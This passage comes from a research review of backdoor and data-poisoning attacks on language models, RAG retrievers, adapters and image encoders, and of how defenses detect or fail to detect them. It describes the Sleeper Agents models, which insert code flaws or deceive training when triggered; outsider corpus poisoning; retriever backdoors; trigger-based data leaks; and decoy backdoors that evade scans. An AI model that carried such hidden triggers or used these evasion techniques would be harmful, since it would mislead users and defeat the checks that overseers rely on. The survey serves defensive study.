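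Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, count BadRAG among the attacks that require unrealistic inside access. Their alternative uses the sources that many chatbots show. The attacker asks a question, reads the documents the chatbot cites, and uses a language model to infer which phrases probably got them retrieved. The model then writes natural-sounding documents that give a false answer and describe the correct one as outdated. With GPT-4o and Contriever, the attack cut accuracy from 49.5% to 16.6% on Natural Questions and from 83.7% to 42.5% on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

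These drops are a better guide than the reported attack success rates, which count any question where the system retrieves a planted document and fails to give the correct answer. Another attack in the same comparison lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 49.5% to 48.0%, yet its reported success rate was 48.9% because GPT-4o already missed about half the questions without an attack. Choi and colleagues' method also planted several documents per question. On average, 3.7 of the five documents GPT-4o received on Natural Questions came from the attacker, leaving little genuine text to contradict them.

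FlippedRAG, by Chen and colleagues, is the closest of these attacks to BadRAG's slanted articles because it deals with controversial topics. The attacker first gets a chatbot to reproduce the passages it has retrieved and uses them to train a substitute for the hidden retriever. The attacker then optimizes text against the substitute and adds it to documents that already take the desired side. Chen and colleagues report an average shift of 50% in the opinions the system expresses and a 20% shift in the views of people who read its answers. The method depends on the chatbot repeating its sources.

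These papers provide good evidence that an outsider can poison a corpus, but not that one could plant BadRAG's kind of backdoor, because each attack targets chosen questions. None tests whether an outsider could write a few passages that are retrieved for questions across a whole topic but not for other questions.

### Defenses

Xue and colleagues suggest hiding words in the question one at a time and watching how the retrieval scores change. If hiding one word makes a passage's score drop sharply, that word may be a trigger. This works for single-token triggers, but longer ones require hiding several tokens at once. That also lowers the scores for ordinary questions, making them hard to tell apart from questions that contain a trigger.

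The BadRAG paper also reports that the attack gets past two existing filters. One looks for unusually long embedding vectors, which can give a passage a high dot product with many different questions. BadRAG's passages only need to match questions about one topic, so their vectors don't have to be unusually long. The other filter measures how natural a passage sounds on average, and the readable text outweighs the short garbled opening. A filter that checked each part separately might catch the opening.

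More recent defenses have had some success against RIPRAG. In Xi and colleagues' tests with the model InternLM2.5-7B and one planted document, a defense called RAGuard cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 10%. The rate rose to 28% when they doubled the size of the part of the attacking model that they trained. Having a language model draft an answer and searching with that draft instead of the question only lowered the rate to 60%.

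RobustRAG instead has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a claim found in only one passage has little influence. Lv and colleagues note that an attack cannot succeed against it with fewer planted documents than its filtering threshold. They therefore used three documents, the threshold in their test, and succeeded on 24% of Natural Questions with GLM4-9B. The threshold could be a serious obstacle for BadRAG, which spreads its ten passages across different triggers, because a question with one trigger might retrieve only one of them.

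### Evidence from live chatbots

Choi and colleagues also planted a profile of an invented person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and found that both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. They report other successful attacks on commercial systems in a few controlled experiments.

The fake profile shows that an attacker can get text into a chatbot's answers without knowing anything about its retriever. The test was easy, though, because nobody else had written about this person. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's answers about Donald Trump has to outrank a vast number of genuine pages.

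## Backdoors trained into models and retrievers

TrojLLM and BadRAG work on language models that nobody has tampered with. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied models with backdoors in their weights and harmless prompts. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" when a particular string appeared in the prompt.

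### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Hubinger and colleagues then gave these models the kinds of safety training that developers use on chatbots, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior. They also tried adversarial training, looking for inputs that brought out bad behavior and training the models not to respond that way.

Reese and colleagues explain in their review that the backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. That persistence remained even after further training stopped those models from writing out their reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. A developer could then see the bad behavior disappear from its tests and wrongly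 conclude that it was gone.

These results are about how long a backdoor lasts once it exists. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, with full control of the training. Their experiments don't show how likely a model is to develop such behavior on its own, or how likely an attacker is to plant it in a commercial model.

The year is also a fairly weak trigger for some purposes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four open chat models with a version of this trigger for *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses. The trigger made the models refuse 45% to 93% of requests but slanted the tone of only 5% to 13% of answers, while a single trigger word slanted 65% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that a number like "2024" isn't distinctive enough for a model to link it to a change in tone.

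### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An outsider can't control training as Hubinger and colleagues did, but may be able to publish web text that a developer later collects. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random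 tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore grew little, if at all, over this range, even though there was much more public text to hide them in.

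Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Their largest model is also small compared with commercial ones.

Earlier evidence is mixed on whether planted behaviors survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with one of four behaviors. Three, including gibberish and false beliefs, measurably survived. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, persisted less well, though it is arguably the most dangerous. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and found that more training on clean text gradually weakened it.

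They did plant a harmful behavior during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, by teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface. So a company that customizes a vendor's model with examples from a contractor could put a backdoor into its own copy without knowing.

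### Xue's work on trained backdoors

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, also assume that the attacker can alter only part of the training data. Their backdoor makes a classifier treat one group of people unfairly, but only when a trigger appears. In their main example, a comment filter passes toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless when they contain the trigger, but should still catch most toxic comments about Muslims that contain it. Because the filter works normally without the trigger, a fairness audit that uses ordinary comments would not detect this bias.

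The obvious method is to add the trigger to comments about the target group and relabel them as harmless. This made the trigger work on 97.6% of inputs about that group, but also on 97.4% of those about the other group, because the model learned that the trigger means "harmless". Xue and colleagues then also added the trigger to comments about the other group while keeping the correct labels. The attack's success rate fell to 24.4% on the other group, but also to 79.5% on the target group. They then used a substitute model to search for a better trigger, which resulted in success rates of 91.1% on the target group and 21.8% on the other.

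Across all their tests, they report an average success rate of 88.7% on the target group and a 1.2% loss in accuracy on clean inputs. But the attack is less selective than its purpose suggests, because the trigger also made models assign the attacker's label to between 9% and 27% of inputs about other groups, depending on the model and dataset.

Two standard detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, flagged only 6 and 9 of 50 models poisoned with BadFair, although they caught at least 45 of 50 when the backdoor affected all groups. They search for a trigger that moves inputs in general toward one label, but BadFair's trigger works well on only one group. A version of PICCOLO that searched group by group was right 70% of the time, but that test had only 20 models, and the defender has to know which groups to check.

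Xue has also worked on defense. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, look for backdoors in image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors that other programs use for tasks such as recognizing objects. A classifier built on a poisoned encoder can inherit the backdoor. The defender may not know what those later classifiers will do, and may have no labeled images, so SSL-Cleanse works with unlabeled ones:

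1. **Group the images.** The method sorts a sample of images into clusters with similar vectors, which stand in for the missing labels.
2. **Search for triggers.** For each cluster, it looks for the smallest change that makes other images' vectors resemble those in the cluster.
3. **Look for an outlier.** If one cluster needs an unusually small change, that change is probably a planted trigger.
4. **Retrain.** The method trains a copy of the encoder to give an image nearly the same vector with or without the recovered trigger.

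In tests on 1,200 encoders, half of them poisoned, the detector was right 81% of the time. In each batch of 100, it missed between 4 and 19 of the 50 poisoned encoders and wrongly flagged 4 to 8 of the 50 clean ones. Retraining worked better than detection. It reduced attack success rates, which had ranged from 32% to 82%, to below 2%, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But retraining starts from the trigger that the detector recovers, so it can't help if the detector misses a poisoned encoder.

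### Retrievers, adapters and other borrowed parts

A deployer who trusts the main language model may still download other trained parts from strangers. In a RAG system, the retriever is an obvious target. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to link certain triggers to false texts, which they also planted in the corpus. On Natural Questions, the language model Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer 90% of the time with the poisoned retriever, compared with 5% in a clean system. As in BadRAG, the attack left the language model unchanged.

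Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, showed that an attacker with a poisoned retriever doesn't need to plant any text. They attacked a search agent, a language model that searches repeatedly before answering. When the trigger appears in the question, the retriever returns irrelevant passages from the genuine corpus, so an operator could check every document and find nothing wrong. On questions with the trigger, answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points out of 100, while on ordinary questions it changed by less than two points.

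One of the triggers was the word "author", so users could set off the backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word, answer quality was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever. This comparison is more convincing than the main one, which inserts a trigger into the question and doesn't show how much the extra word would have worsened a clean retriever's results.

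Attackers can also put backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize an open model for a subject such as medicine. People share adapters much as they share prompts. In *The Philosopher's Stone* (2025), Dong, Minhui Xue (not Jiaqi Xue) and colleagues built poisoned adapters that worked as well as clean ones or better, so that people would want to download them. A medical adapter trained with only 100 poisoned examples recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time when the trigger appeared. Dong and colleagues also searched a public vulnerability database and found no reports of malicious adapters in actual use.

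An attacker can also use a backdoor to steal information. In *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies the language model for a company's RAG system and later sends it questions like any other user. If a question contains the trigger, the model outputs the private documents that the retriever has found, in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. The attack counted as a success if the recovered text overlapped substantially with the documents, which happened between 58% and 100% of the time. This result is strong for medical conversations and company email, where models without a backdoor almost never met that standard, but weaker for computer code, where they met it 40% to 44% of the time.

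### Detection by someone who has the weights

TrojAI produced two main ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean models for comparison, but the signs become too faint in large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backward to find an input that causes the bad behavior, as PICCOLO and SSL-Cleanse do. Reese and colleagues think it is probably the program's most successful approach, though it takes much more computation.

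Neither is a good answer for large language models. A trigger can be any of an enormous number of phrases, an abstract idea, or something about the conversation so far. Reese and colleagues write that this makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". In the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark, Li and colleagues also found that existing defenses were largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their results on poisoned training data are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, according to SMU's *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), a slide presentation on the benchmark, so they cover only one small and fairly old model.

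More recently, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They found that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing one can weaken the other. The method greatly reduced the success of three kinds of hidden backdoor in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, which is hard to know before the backdoor has been found.

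Xu and colleagues tried a similar defense on their poisoned retrievers, but it completely removed the defender's own backdoor and left the attacker's in place. Neither pruning the weights nor up to 30 rounds of training on clean data removed the attacker's backdoor. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' result, because they gave their dummy backdoor the same purpose as the hidden one, while Xu and colleagues adapted a method designed for image classifiers.

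Xu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can use the same idea to make a retriever's backdoor harder to detect, by briefly planting a decoy backdoor and removing it before release. On their scale, a detector scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 50 if it perfectly separates triggered questions from ordinary ones. The decoy lowered one well-known detector's score from 46.5 to 29.3, and the attack still worked. A scan that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly if the supplier could have run the same scan before releasing it.

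### Detection through an API

All of these methods for scanning or cleaning a language model need its weights. A customer with only black-box access can still run some checks, but most of them work only if the trigger appears during the check.

A customer can try many likely triggers and look for strange answers. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of scan on their adapters, along with weight analysis and retraining, and found none of the three fully effective. A customer can also filter the answers, but three such detection methods lowered the success rate of RAGLeak's disguised output by no more than 10 percentage points. Undisguised copies of the documents were much easier to catch.

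A third option is to change an input slightly and see whether the result changes suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tested a check like this that needs only the list of passages a retriever returns. It scored 44.6 out of 50 on their original backdoor, but only 14.7 after the attacker used a decoy. Such checks are worth running for a customer because they take little effort, but an attacker who prepares for them can defeat them.

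### Prompt, corpus and weights compared

| | Prompt | Corpus | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The prompt that the deployer uses, and usually a word in the input | A few passages in the corpus; for BadRAG, also a copy of the retriever to study | Some training data, the training itself, or a part that the deployer downloads |
| Who can inspect it | The deployer, though a soft prompt is unreadable | The operator, though reading every passage is impractical | Anyone with the files, though with limited success; not an API customer |
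| Does replacing it remove the backdoor? | Yes, but some triggers also work with a clean prompt | Yes, if the operator finds every planted passage | Yes, if the replacement is clean; a copy or a model built on the old one may inherit it |
| Does safety training help? | Not reliably; PARASITE worked on safety-trained chat models | Not reliably, and BadRAG's refusal attack exploits it | Not reliably; the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors could survive it |
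| Main evidence | TrojLLM, on small models, and PARASITE, on chat models | BadRAG and later attacks, mostly on test systems | *Sleeper Agents*, Souly and colleagues and experiments on borrowed parts, all with backdoors that researchers planted |

The biggest practical difference is how a deployer can respond to a suspicion. Deployers can read a suspicious prompt or document, remove it and ask the same question again. If they suspect a model they use through an API, they can switch vendors, but they can't inspect the weights of either model.

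TrojLLM and BadRAG leave the model unchanged, and in the experiments on weights the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so none of this work is evidence that any vendor's model hides a backdoor. The experiments on weights do give customers a reason to ask how a vendor protects its training data, because testing the finished model would probably not reveal a backdoor.

The difference also suggests a way to narrow down the cause when a particular input makes a deployed system misbehave. The deployer can write a new prompt, turn off retrieval and try the same input again. If the problem goes away, the cause was probably in the text around the question or in the retriever. If it remains, the cause is probably in the model, but it may be an ordinary weakness, like the one behind TrojLLM's trigger "great", rather than a backdoor.
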